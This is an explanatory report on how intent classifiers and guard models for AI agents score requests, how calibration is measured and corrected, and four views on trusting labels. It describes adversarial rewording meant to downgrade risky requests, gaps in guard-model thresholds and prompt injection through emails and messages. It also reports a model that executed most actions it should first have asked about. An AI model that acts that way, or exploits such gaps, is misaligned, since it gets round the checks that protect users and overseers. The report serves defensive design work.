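# Calibration and adversarial robustness of intent classifiers for AI agent requests

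## From a request to an intent label and a confidence score

An intent classifier is a model that reads a request in ordinary language and assigns it one label from a fixed set. AI agents are programs, now usually built around a language model, that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a payment system or a calendar. Designers often place an intent classifier near the front of an agent system because the agent's next step should depend on the kind of request. The intent label may name the user's task, such as "check balance", or a level of risk, such as "high risk". The classifier also produces a confidence score between 0 and 1, which the rest of the system treats as the probability that the label is right. If the score is high enough, the agent acts on the label. Otherwise, it asks a question, hands the request to a person or refuses.

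Companies were selling services that returned an intent label and a score before today's AI agents existed. Liu, Eshghi and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Natural Language Understanding Services for building Conversational Agents*, compared four popular services for building chatbots, and all four returned an intent with some kind of score. Rasa, LUIS and Watson scored the intent itself. Dialogflow returned a single overall score, not one specific to the intent or to the details (dates, names, places) it had extracted from the sentence. None of the four could return two intents for one request, and none took the earlier conversation into account. These limits sometimes led chatbots to give irrelevant answers, and they may lead an agent to carry out the wrong transaction.

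### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer asks a bank's agent, "Why is there an extra fee on my card payment?" Cheng, Yang and Lin (2026) use nearly the same example in *Risk-Calibrated Intent Routing for Conversational AI via Signed Lexical Evidence* to show why intent classification is harder than it looks. The words "card payment" appear in requests about both declined payments and unexpected fees, which call for different responses. The paper's classifier is small enough to follow from start to finish.

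The sentence encoder MiniLM, a pretrained neural network that stays unchanged here, turns the request into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. A linear head then computes a raw score, or logit, for each label by multiplying each of the 384 numbers by a weight and adding the results. The head learns these weights from correctly labeled requests. The classifier picks the label with the largest logit.

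Logits can be negative and have no upper limit, so they can't serve as probabilities. The softmax function converts them. For a label $k$ with logit $z_k$, the score is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over all the labels on the list. Say there are only three labels, and the fee question gets a logit of 4 for "unexpected fee", 1 for "declined payment" and 0 for "lost card". Then $e^4 \approx 54.6$, $e^1 \approx 2.7$ and $e^0 = 1$, which add up to about 58.3. The top score is 54.6 / 58.3, or about 0.94. The other two labels get about 0.05 and 0.02.

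The scores from this formula always add up to 1 over the labels on the list, so even a question about the weather would receive a banking label, possibly with a high score, unless the designer adds a label for "none of these". The formula also doesn't ensure that labels with a score of 0.94 are right 94% of the time. Halving all three logits leaves the winning label unchanged but lowers its score to about 0.74. Agreement between score and accuracy is called calibration, and it has to come from training or a later correction.

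The last step is a comparison. A threshold is the score at which the system switches from one response to another. With a threshold of 0.90, the agent accepts "unexpected fee" and starts the workflow for fee inquiries, which might look up the transaction and explain the charge. With a threshold of 0.95 the same request leads to deferral: the agent declines to act on the label and asks the customer whether the problem is a fee or a declined payment. (Some systems apply the threshold to the gap between the two largest logits, here 3, instead of the softmax score.)

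### Task labels and risk labels

"Unexpected fee" is a task label, which selects a workflow, a tool or another model. For instance, *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (Chen, Yang and Hayou, 2026) studies classifiers that sort prompts into mathematics, code and general text so that a specialised model can answer each. Risk labels determine whether to allow, ask or refuse. A guard model is a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe for another model or agent to process.

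*BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a study of guardrails for Bangla language models, specifies such a policy in full. A softmax over the risk labels gives the probability of "unsafe" and an uncertainty score, which is 1 minus the largest probability. The system refuses a prompt if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43. Otherwise it sends the prompt for review if the uncertainty is at least 0.45, and allows the rest. The system can therefore refuse a prompt even when "unsafe" isn't the most probable label, which seems reasonable when a miss is worse than a false alarm. But it never sends a prompt for review if all the probability is on "unsafe" and one other label, because whenever "unsafe" is below 0.43, the uncertainty is too. For example, a prompt with 0.42 on "unsafe" and 0.58 on "safe" has an uncertainty of 0.42, so the system allows it without review.

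*SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) describes a guard model with three risk labels: EXECUTE, ASK and REFUSE. Each time the agent proposes an action, the model receives that action, the user's task, the steps so far and sometimes a note on the user's preferences, since the right label can depend on whose account the action affects. If REFUSE is the most probable label, the system blocks the action. Otherwise, it divides the probability of EXECUTE by the sum of the probabilities of EXECUTE and ASK, and executes the action if the result reaches an adjustable threshold. Because this calculation leaves out REFUSE, the system can execute an action even when the probability of REFUSE is high. For example, with probabilities of 0.50 for EXECUTE, 0.05 for ASK and 0.45 for REFUSE, the result is about 0.91, so a system with a threshold of 0.90 executes the action.

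Many agents use both types of label. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a system built around a language model with 4 billion parameters. An input check first admits or rejects each request, and an intent classifier then chooses how to handle the admitted ones. The fee question would pass the check and go on to the fee workflow. The intent classifier also has a safety role, because it can assign a label for signs of self-harm, which changes the instructions for the reply. Zhou and colleagues also ran a version in which the input check still recorded its rejections but no longer blocked any requests. The share of 200 harmful requests that the system intercepted fell from 81.5% to 54.0%. The labels were the same in both versions, so the entire drop came from not enforcing the rejections.

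### Four kinds of classifier

A fixed sentence encoder with a small trained head, as in the fee example, needs the least compute. The score is the softmax over the head's logits. In *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*, Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020) trained such a classifier on ten examples for each of 77 banking intents and evaluated it, all in about a minute on a laptop-grade processor.

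Fine-tuning also adjusts the encoder to the training examples. This changes the logits, but the score still comes from a softmax over the labels. Casanueva and colleagues tested a 340-million-parameter version of BERT, a language encoder, and measured 87.2% accuracy on the banking intents with the encoder fixed and 93.7% after fine-tuning.

The third option needs no training. The designer gives a general language model the list of labels and the request, and asks it to name one. This is attractive when the list changes often, but there is no head and no obvious score. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, compared the main ways of getting one from eleven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download):

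- Ask the model to state its confidence, as a percentage or on a scale from "not at all confident" to "completely confident".
- Put the question ten times with some randomness switched on, and take the share of answers that agree with the majority. The score can then move only in steps of about 0.1.
- Show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of "True".
- Restrict the output to valid labels and compute the score from the probabilities of the tokens, the word pieces that language models read and write.

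Scores from label tokens separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence or repeated sampling did. When one correct and one wrong prediction were picked at random, the correct one had the higher score 74% to 77% of the time with the token methods, against 57% to 66% with the other two, where chance would be 50%. Most labels consist of several tokens, and a label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long label can score lower than a short one just because it is long. Researchers divide by length in various ways to correct for this, and each way gives a somewhat different score. Replacing the labels with single letters avoids the problem, but it lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on average in Cook and Song's tests.

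When the model may write freely, the probability of its text is an even less reliable guide, because the text might not be a valid label. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) let 41 models answer this way in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*. Because of this problem, they examined confidence on only one of their nine datasets, the one with short, compact labels, and they call the score approximate even there.

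Guard models built on language models mostly use the token route with two possible answers. *Granite Guardian* (2024) has the model begin its reply with "Yes" (risky) or "No". It then adds up the probabilities of each word's variants among the most likely tokens, so that differences in capitalization don't split the score. Other systems produce scores that aren't based on estimated probabilities. In *SafeHarness* (2026), a security design for agents, a language model answers SAFE, UNCERTAIN or UNSAFE, and the program converts these answers to hard-coded risk scores of 0.15, 0.55 and 0.85, which look the same in a log as scores from a softmax.

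The fourth kind of classifier uses a language model's internal activations, the numbers that the model computes while it processes the request. An agent's model computes these anyway, so the classifier adds very little computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers, or probes, to tell high-stakes conversations from low-stakes ones using the activations at layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. A probe computes one number $f$ and turns it into a score with the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-f})$, which is the same as a softmax over two labels with logits $f$ and 0. The training examples were synthetic, and the test conversations came from other sources, many of them real. With the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language-model classifier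 caught 55% using roughly a million times as much computation. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither would be adequate as the only safeguard if false alarms directly affected users, and suggest using the probe as a first filter that sends doubtful cases to a larger model. They defined "doubtful" as close to the median score rather than to 0.5, because the probe's scores were imperfectly calibrated.

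### Three public test sets

Much of the research on task labels uses three collections of requests. BANKING77, from Casanueva and colleagues, contains 13,083 customer-service queries labeled with 77 banking intents. Some intents overlap on purpose. For example, "failed top-up" and "reverted top-up" are different labels, and the individual words in a query often don't show which one applies. HWU64, from Liu and colleagues, contains 25,716 requests to an imagined home robot, with 64 intents in 21 domains such as alarms, music and takeaway food. Paid online workers wrote these requests in answer to questions about how they would ask for something.

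*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150, which has 22,500 requests under 150 intents in 10 domains, plus 1,200 out-of-scope requests that fit none of those intents. A fine-tuned BERT with a threshold on its probability classified 96.2% of the in-scope requests correctly but recognised only 52.3% of the out-of-scope ones. It gave each of the other out-of-scope requests one of the 150 labels and a score above the threshold, so a real assistant would have responded to something the user hadn't asked.

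BANKING77 allows a rough comparison of classifiers. The table adds a recent trained classifier from *DeepOpen* (2026).

| Classifier | Accuracy on BANKING77 |
|---|---|
| Fixed MiniLM encoder, linear head (Cheng and colleagues) | 92.0% |
| Two fixed encoders combined, small head (Casanueva and colleagues) | 93.4% |
| Fine-tuned BERT (Casanueva and colleagues) | 93.7% |
| Single encoder with classification head (*DeepOpen*) | 94.1% |
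| Prompted 4-billion-parameter model, label definitions only (Zhou and colleagues) | 27.8% |
| The same model with similar labelled examples in the prompt (Zhou and colleagues) | 82.7% |
| Best of 41 prompted models of up to 9 billion parameters (Ganesh and colleagues) | below 80% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Zhou and colleagues tested on 2,002 queries and Ganesh and colleagues on 500. The prompted models are also small by current standards, so the last three rows don't show the best that prompting can do. Still, six years of work on trained classifiers have moved the figure by only about one point, and overlapping labels may account for much of the remaining error.

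High accuracy on these collections is weak evidence of safety, because they include neither attackers nor consequences. The people who wrote the requests had no reason to want one label rather than another. No money moves when a classifier confuses two kinds of top-up, and that mistake counts the same as any other.

### Errors, shifts and chosen wording

For risk labels, false positives (harmless requests labeled risky) and false negatives (risky requests labeled harmless) have to be counted separately. Zhou and colleagues tested SafeShield, with its input and output checks both running, on 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts. It blocked 176 of the harmful prompts and let 179 of the benign ones pass, which makes 24 false negatives and 21 false positives. NeMo Guardrails, a widely used toolkit running on the same language model, had no false positives and 96 false negatives. Its accuracy was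 76%, even though it missed almost half of the harmful prompts.

Moving a threshold usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other. With three labels, the same tradeoff appears between acting and asking. In the Safety Sentry experiments, DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, asked needlessly about only 3.7% of the requests it should have executed, but it executed more than 57% of those it should have asked about first. A downgrade is an error in which a high-risk request receives a low-risk label. It is the most serious error for an agent, because a low-risk label usually removes the question or human check that might have caught the mistake.

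All these rates hold for requests like those in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the requests that designers used to build or tune a classifier and those it later receives, and even a slight shift can change the rates. Cheng and colleagues' full system adds evidence from individual words to the gap between the top logits. They set its threshold with a target of at most 5% errors among the requests it acted on, then swapped two neighbouring letters in one word of each test request. On BANKING77, the system acted on 74% of requests instead of 90%, and its error rate on those requests rose from 2.7% to 6.0%. On CLINC150, it still acted on 99% of requests, and its error rate rose from 5% to 19%.

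Unlike typing mistakes, which are accidental, adversarial phrasing is wording that someone chooses to change the classifier's label while still requesting the same thing. An error rate is an average over requests that weren't worded to affect the label, whereas a person using adversarial phrasing is looking for the exceptions to that average. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 produce a softmax score of 0.94 whether the 4 belongs to the correct label or to the one that person wanted, so the score doesn't show when the attempt has succeeded.

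Before letting an agent act on that 0.94, its designer would want to know whether labels with a score of 0.94 are right about 94% of the time, and whether they are still right that often when someone has chosen the request's wording to change the label.

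## Four views of how far an intent label can be trusted

Researchers disagree about how much an agent should do based on that 0.94. Some would let the agent act on the label once the designer has checked the scores against labeled requests, provided the agent asks about doubtful requests. Others see the training as the problem and would fix it first. A third group doubts that anyone can judge a request from its words alone. A fourth wouldn't grant permission based on a label, whatever its score.

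This grouping into four views is this report's own, and many authors combine two or more of them. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), a paper on agents in shared data systems, makes one of the same distinctions, between enforcement in which a model takes part in the decision and enforcement that happens entirely outside the model.

### The calibration view: act on high scores, ask about the rest

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) proposed letting deep networks decline to answer. The general idea was already about 60 years old. Every classifier makes mistakes, but if it can abstain where mistakes are most likely, the designer can hold the error rate on the remaining requests to a chosen level.

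Their selective classifier has two parts: an ordinary classifier $f$, and a selection function $g$ that decides whether to use its answer. Coverage is the share of requests that $g$ accepts, and selective error, $R(f,g)$, is the error rate among them. The designer picks a target error rate $r^*$ and a small probability $\delta$. The method then uses labeled examples to find a threshold for which

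$$\Pr\{R(f,g) > r^*\} < \delta$$

The chance of drawing examples so unrepresentative that the true error rate exceeds the target is less than $\delta$. Older methods asked the designer to assign a penalty to each mistake and each abstention. Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that such penalties are often hard to specify, for instance when a self-driving car hands control back to its driver. A designer can usually specify a tolerable error rate more easily.

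The method needs scores that rank requests well, but they don't have to be true probabilities. If a bank's classifier inflated every request's score without changing their order, the method would set a higher threshold and accept the same requests. A designer who holds this view can therefore either calibrate the scores or leave them alone and set the threshold from labeled data. The second option supports a guarantee about the error rate even when a score of 0.94 doesn't mean a 94% chance that the label is correct.

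*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turns the choice of threshold into a series of statistical tests. Each test starts from the assumption that a candidate threshold's error rate is above the target, and the threshold passes only if the labeled data give enough evidence to reject that assumption. Suppose a threshold of 0.90 accepts 100 labeled requests and one of them has the wrong label. The observed error rate is 1%, but a true rate of about 4.7% would still produce one error or none 5% of the time. If $\delta$ is 5%, the threshold therefore passes for a target of 5% and fails for a target of 4%. Testing many thresholds at once usually requires a stricter standard. If no threshold passes, the method doesn't return one. The method works for any model without retraining, which is convenient for a company that replaces its models often. But the labeled requests have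 to be independent draws from the same source as future requests.

Cheng and colleagues apply this reasoning to intent labels. They note that the guarantee covers only the average over all accepted requests. A bank could therefore meet a 5% error target overall while its "transfer money" label was wrong far more often. They also say that their experiments don't show that the method detects out-of-scope requests or that whatever the agent does next is safe. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) extends the approach to whole runs of a tool-using agent and adds an alarm for drift in the incoming data. When the risk score or the alarm crosses its limit, the agent can abstain, search again, use a safer tool or call a person.

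Even a perfectly calibrated score may be the wrong basis for deciding when to step in, according to Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*. They consider two agent runs with the same probability of failure. Handing over to an expert would rescue one run, while the other is beyond saving. What matters is the advantage of intervening at state $h$,

$$\tau(h) = Q_{\text{intervene}}(h) - Q_{\text{continue}}(h)$$

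where $Q$ is the expected value of what follows, costs included. A failure score describes only what happens if the agent continues. Recalibrating it with an increasing function leaves the runs in the same order, so it can't separate two runs that share a score. Something similar probably applies to intent labels. A customer who phrased a request clumsily will clear things up if the agent asks, whereas a customer who chose the wording to get a particular label will just confirm the false reading.

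### The training view: teach the classifier that wording doesn't matter

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, studied guard models that check a language model's replies. They found that two polite refusals with the same meaning could fall on opposite sides of the line between safe and unsafe. On their account, this is a gap in training. Developers train guard models on labeled examples, but nothing in that training requires two wordings of the same reply to get the same label. Pinneri and Louizos want developers to make this a training objective in its own right. For a guard model $G$, an original text $a_0$ and any paraphrase $a_i$ that keeps its meaning, the requirement is

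$$\text{label}(G(a_i)) = \text{label}(G(a_0))$$

Developers can train for this by generating paraphrases automatically and penalising differences between their scores, so they don't need more human labels.

Pinneri and Louizos also treat robustness to natural variation as a prerequisite for resisting attacks. In their view, if a guard model changes its label when someone innocently rephrases a sentence, there's little reason to expect it to withstand someone who chooses the phrasing to fool it. They present their work as a complement to research on attacks.

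The full training view goes a step beyond what they claim, by treating downgrades under adversarial phrasing as a fault that better data and objectives can reduce. The step is a natural one, because a classifier that labeled the plain version of every request correctly, and met the requirement for every rewording, would never downgrade a risky request.

Training on a sample of paraphrases doesn't guarantee that a model will give every paraphrase the same label, and an attacker can look outside that sample. A model can also be consistent without being accurate, as it would be if it labeled everything "safe". Pinneri and Louizos reworded replies, so it's unclear whether their results apply to users' requests.

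The results link the training view to the calibration view. Training guard models for consistency also made them better calibrated, and correcting the calibration of already trained models reduced the differences in their outputs between paraphrases. If the same holds for requests, improving either consistency or calibration may also improve the other somewhat.

### The context view: the words don't settle the risk

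In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) argue that a request's risk depends on which agent receives it. For example, asking a security agent to analyse a message containing instructions meant to hijack an AI agent is ordinary work, but telling a travel-planning agent to follow that message is an attack. They also worry about requests that look nothing like an attack and need only tools the agent is allowed to use, but have nothing to do with the purpose for which the organisation deployed the agent.

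Copty and colleagues at Microsoft would therefore give the classifier an intent profile, a structured summary of what the organisation, the agent's role and its developer require. This trusted summary excludes the user's aim, because that may be legitimate, mistaken or malicious. The classifier has to judge the aim against the summary. The researchers also distinguish an attempt from its result. An agent that refuses a hostile request has stayed within its purpose, but a classifier can tell this only if it sees the agent's actions as well as the request.

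*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) gives the argument a mathematical form. Suppose a customer writes, "Send my account summary to my accountant." In one situation the bank's records show that the accountant may receive it, and in the other the customer withdrew that permission last month. If the classifier sees only the text, it receives the same input both times. A classifier that always gives the same output for the same input must be wrong in one of the two situations. One that answers at random, allowing the request with probability $p$, is right with probability $p$ in one situation and $1-p$ in the other. If both are equally common, its expected accuracy is

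$$\tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Training cannot change this while the relevant fact is missing from the input, but adding the bank's records to the input removes the obstacle. The proof therefore does not show how often the fact is missing in practice, which is the question that separates this view from the previous two.

Someone who favours calibration can reasonably reply that, in the equal case, a calibrated classifier would score such requests at 0.5 and the agent would ask. But if the accountant lacks permission in only one case out of a hundred, the calibrated score is 0.99 and the agent sends the summary. A 1% error rate may be fine for honest mistakes. However, a person who wants the summary to go to someone without permission can bring about the rare case deliberately, and the score will still be 0.99.

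### The rules view: a label may inform, but rules grant permission

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) argue that filters and model training can detect most attacks but give no strong assurance that a certain action can't happen. People asked to confirm actions tire of doing so, and attackers can deceive them. For critical uses such as banking and medicine, Costa and colleagues want checks that always give the same answer in the same circumstances.

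Their system, Fides, labels each piece of data by how secret and how trustworthy it is. These security labels are different from intent labels. Once text from an untrusted email enters the agent's working context, a rule can bar the agent from emailing outside addresses, even if a classifier rated the text harmless. CaMeL, a similar system, limits how untrusted data can influence an agent's actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a typical rule that lets a tool send data out only if every recipient has permission to read it.

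*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write such rules themselves. Each rule consists of an event, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The rule applies just before any transfer. If the recipient isn't a verified family member, the agent has to ask for confirmation, so a new colleague also called Bob doesn't get the money by accident. Because the rule applies to the transfer rather than the wording of the request, rewording the request has no effect on the rule. This is probably the best argument for the rules view when the concern is adversarial phrasing.

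Two papers spell out what counts as a rule in this sense. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) uses the name "Pretty Please" for policies that exist only as instructions to a model. These can guide the model but don't enforce anything, so the paper recommends hard mechanisms wherever designers can define the policy precisely enough. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) requires that no model help make the decision, that the system deny the action if the policy is unavailable, and that no tool call run without an explicit "allow".

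Rules also have gaps. Fides treats the user's messages as trusted, so it protects against a poisoned email better than against a dishonest customer. Copty and colleagues ask where the specification behind the rules should come from. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) shows that checking actions one at a time can miss their combined effect. An agent with calendar access might pass every check and still reveal something the user never agreed to share, such as that a busy slot is a confidential interview.

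### Where the views meet and where they part

Designers often mix these approaches. AgentSpec's rules can trigger a language model to re-examine its own plan, which adds a probabilistic judgment to a rule-based system. In *ActGov* (2026), a model translates the context into values from a fixed list, and rules determine the decision from those values, although a wrong translation could presumably still lead to a wrong decision. An Oracle vendor blog post describes a prototype in which each action must pass an intent check and a separate policy check. If a user asks for the monthly sales report and the agent tries to delete it, the intent check blocks the deletion even if the user has permission to delete files. If the agent tries to read another team's private report, the intent check might allow it, but the policy check blocks it.

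How much weight each part of such a mixture should carry depends on five questions.

- Are the scores of current classifiers calibrated? If they aren't, a designer who wants a reliable threshold has to set it from labeled requests or correct the scores first.
- Do guarantees survive a shift in the requests? The proofs behind the calibration view assume that future requests resemble the labeled ones, and an attacker has every reason to send different ones.
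- Can training stop downgrades? Success against the paraphrases used in training would count for little if people could easily find others that still work.
- Does the text of a request reveal its intent? If identical words rarely call for different decisions, a classifier that reads only the request may be good enough.
- What error rate can a permission tolerate? Sending 5% of fee questions to the wrong workflow is a nuisance. Approving 5% of fraudulent transfers could be ruinous, but rules that block too many honest ones also have a cost.

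## How calibration is measured and corrected

To check whether labels with a score of 0.94 are right about 94% of the time, a designer needs correctly labeled requests that weren't used to train the classifier. In the basic check, the designer groups requests with similar scores and counts how many of the classifier's labels are right. The same classifier can appear well or poorly calibrated depending on how similar the scores in a group must be and which of its scores the designer checks.

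### The definition and the reliability diagram

Researchers still use the definition that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) gave in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Let $\hat{Y}$ be the label the classifier picks, $\hat{P}$ its confidence score and $Y$ the correct label. The classifier is perfectly calibrated if

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

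So out of 100 requests with a score of 0.8, about 80 should have the right label.

Researchers can't measure calibration exactly with a test set, because softmax scores can take any value between 0 and 1 and only one request may have a score of 0.9412. They therefore divide the range into bins and compute the mean confidence and accuracy in each. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. If the classifier is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many requests each bin contains, so a point far from the diagonal may be based on only five requests.

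### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. With $n$ requests in $M$ bins,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of requests in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence there.

For example, a classifier might label 1,000 requests that fall into two confidence bins. The first bin has 600 requests with a mean confidence of 0.95, and the classifier labels 90% of them correctly. The second has 400 requests with a mean confidence of 0.70, and it labels 60% of them correctly. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.10. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its bin's share of the requests, so it is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration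 error, which is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.10.

ECE doesn't capture the direction of each gap between confidence and accuracy. This matters because overconfidence makes an agent act on wrong labels, while underconfidence makes it ask unnecessary questions.

### How the bins change the result

If the classifier in the example labeled 80% of the 400 requests correctly instead of 60%, it would be underconfident by 0.10 on those requests and still overconfident by 0.05 on the other 600. The ECE would still be 0.07. But if the designer put all 1,000 requests into one bin, the mean confidence would be 0.85 and the accuracy 0.86, so the ECE would drop to 0.01 because the two errors mostly cancel out.

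Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, the binned calibration error is never higher than the true error. They also showed that, for any choice of bins, a classifier could have a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49. In their test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the error measured with 15 bins was about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

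Using as many bins as possible doesn't solve the problem, because small bins are noisy. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier gives every request a score very close to 0.9, and the bins are so narrow that each contains one request. The accuracy in each bin is then either 1 or 0, so the gap is 0.1 nine times out of ten and 0.9 otherwise. The ECE is about 0.18, even though the classifier has no calibration error. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that, without assumptions about the data, no estimator can reliably recover the squared version of the calibration error from a finite sample.

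In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), a study of classifiers that label the parts of an image, going from 20 to 50 bins barely changed the ECE of most methods and left their ranking the same. Those bins probably held far more data than a few thousand requests would provide, because images supply a label for every pixel. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) reports that ECE on synthetic data changed by up to 0.02 between 5 and 50 bins. A change of that size is too small to matter when comparing a classifier with an ECE of 0.30 to one with 0.10, but it matters a lot if the agent may be wrong only 1% of the time.

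The position of the bins can matter as much as their number. With ten bins of equal width, every score above 0.90 falls into the same bin, and many guard models put most of their scores there. An ECE computed this way can't show whether a score of 0.99 is safer to act on than 0.91. Bins that each contain the same number of requests divide this crowded region more finely.

### Scoring rules that reward the true probability

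The Brier score avoids bins altogether. For each request, let $p_i$ be the confidence score and let $y_i$ be 1 if the label is right and 0 if it's wrong. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Log loss is the average of $-\ln(p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. Lower values are better.

Both are strictly proper scoring rules. In the terms of Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they believe, and any other statement has a worse one. To see why, suppose a label has a 90% chance of being right and the classifier reports a score of $q$. The expected Brier penalty is

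$$0.9(1-q)^2 + 0.1q^2 = 0.09 + (q - 0.9)^2$$

which is smallest at $q = 0.9$. Reporting 0.99 raises the penalty from 0.090 to 0.098, and reporting 0.80 raises it to 0.100. The square is essential here. If the penalty were the plain distance between $q$ and the outcome, its expected value would be $0.9 - 0.8q$, and the best strategy would be to claim certainty every time. According to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), Brier remarked when he proposed his score that it couldn't be "gamed".

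A wrong label with a score of 0.99 adds 0.98 to the Brier total, and one with a score of 0.9999 adds only slightly more. With two labels, the log loss for the same mistakes is about 4.6 and 9.2, and it has no upper limit. Log loss is therefore more sensitive than the Brier score to harmful requests that the classifier passes with near certainty, though a few of them can dominate the average.

Proper scoring rules also have a practical justification. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) points out that if a system always takes the action that looks best according to its probabilities, the loss it incurs is itself a proper scoring rule. This applies to an agent that decides whether to act, ask or refuse based on a score and how serious each mistake would be.

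### Calibration and ranking

A classifier can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero and still be useless for deciding which requests an agent should act on. If it's right on 78% of requests and reports a confidence of 0.78 for every one, it's perfectly calibrated, but any confidence threshold makes the agent act on all of them or none. A classifier can also be badly calibrated and still give every wrong label a lower confidence than every correct one.

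AUROC measures only ranking, as the chance that a randomly chosen correct label has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The table compares four sets of scores for the original 1,000 requests, of which the classifier labels 780 correctly. All requests in a group are assumed to have exactly the same score, and each distinct score is its own bin.

| Scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
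|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for one group, 0.70 for the other | 0.07 | 0.156 | 0.71 |
| 0.90 and 0.60, the groups' true accuracies | 0 | 0.150 | 0.71 |
| 0.78 for every request | 0 | 0.172 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 for every right label, 0.98 for every wrong one | 0.22 | 0.211 | 1.00 |

By ECE alone, the 0.78 classifier beats the original one. The Brier score reverses the order, because it depends on both calibration and the ability to tell requests apart. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) gives the formula. If $q_k$ is the score of group $k$, $a_k$ its accuracy and $n_k$ its size, then

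$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(q_k - a_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}a_k(1-a_k)$$

The left-hand sum is the calibration term, and the right-hand sum is the refinement term. For the original scores, these terms are 0.0055 and 0.150. Replacing the scores 0.95 and 0.70 with the true accuracies reduces the calibration term to zero and leaves the refinement term unchanged.

The classifier in the last row has the worst ECE and Brier score of the four, yet a threshold of 0.985 would separate all its mistakes from its correct labels. This is why the selective classifiers of Geifman and El-Yaniv need only a good ranking and a threshold set from labeled requests. A designer who wants to compare the expected loss from acting with the loss from asking also needs calibrated confidence scores.

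*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) divides refinement further into two parts. Correcting the scores after training changes neither part, because it affects only calibration. The first part is information that was in the input but got lost when the classifier reduced the request to a score, and recovering it takes a better classifier. The second is uncertainty that the input leaves open, as with the request about the customer's accountant, and only a more informative input can reduce it.

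*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports both Brier score and ECE for a guardrail that reads the start of a language model's reply and estimates the chance that the full reply will be unsafe. The paper compares this estimate with the share of 16 sampled continuations that a judge model labels unsafe, rather than with a single yes-or-no outcome. A correct estimate of 0.5 then has a penalty close to 0, whereas the ordinary Brier penalty would be 0.25. The paper's Brier scores are therefore not comparable with those from studies that use single outcomes.

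### Correcting scores after training

Guo and colleagues made these corrections a standard topic in deep learning. Researchers had found in 2005 that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-label tasks. In 2017, Guo and colleagues tested a 110-layer network on photographs in 100 categories and measured an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for a small five-layer network of an older design. The ECE of their text classifiers ranged from 0.9% to 8.0%.

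A plausible but unproven explanation for this overconfidence is that training usually minimises log loss. Once a large network labels almost all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the loss by making its scores more extreme. It then gives extreme scores to new examples too, including some that it labels incorrectly. The networks studied don't resemble today's language models, so the figures are only of historical interest, but designers still use the corrections.

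Most corrections leave the classifier unchanged. The designer runs it on held-out labeled requests and fits a small function that adjusts its scores to match its accuracy more closely. The simplest method is histogram binning, which replaces each score with the classifier's accuracy on the held-out requests in the same score bin, as in the second row of the table.

**Platt scaling** is for classifiers with two labels. It takes the logit $z$ and computes

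$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

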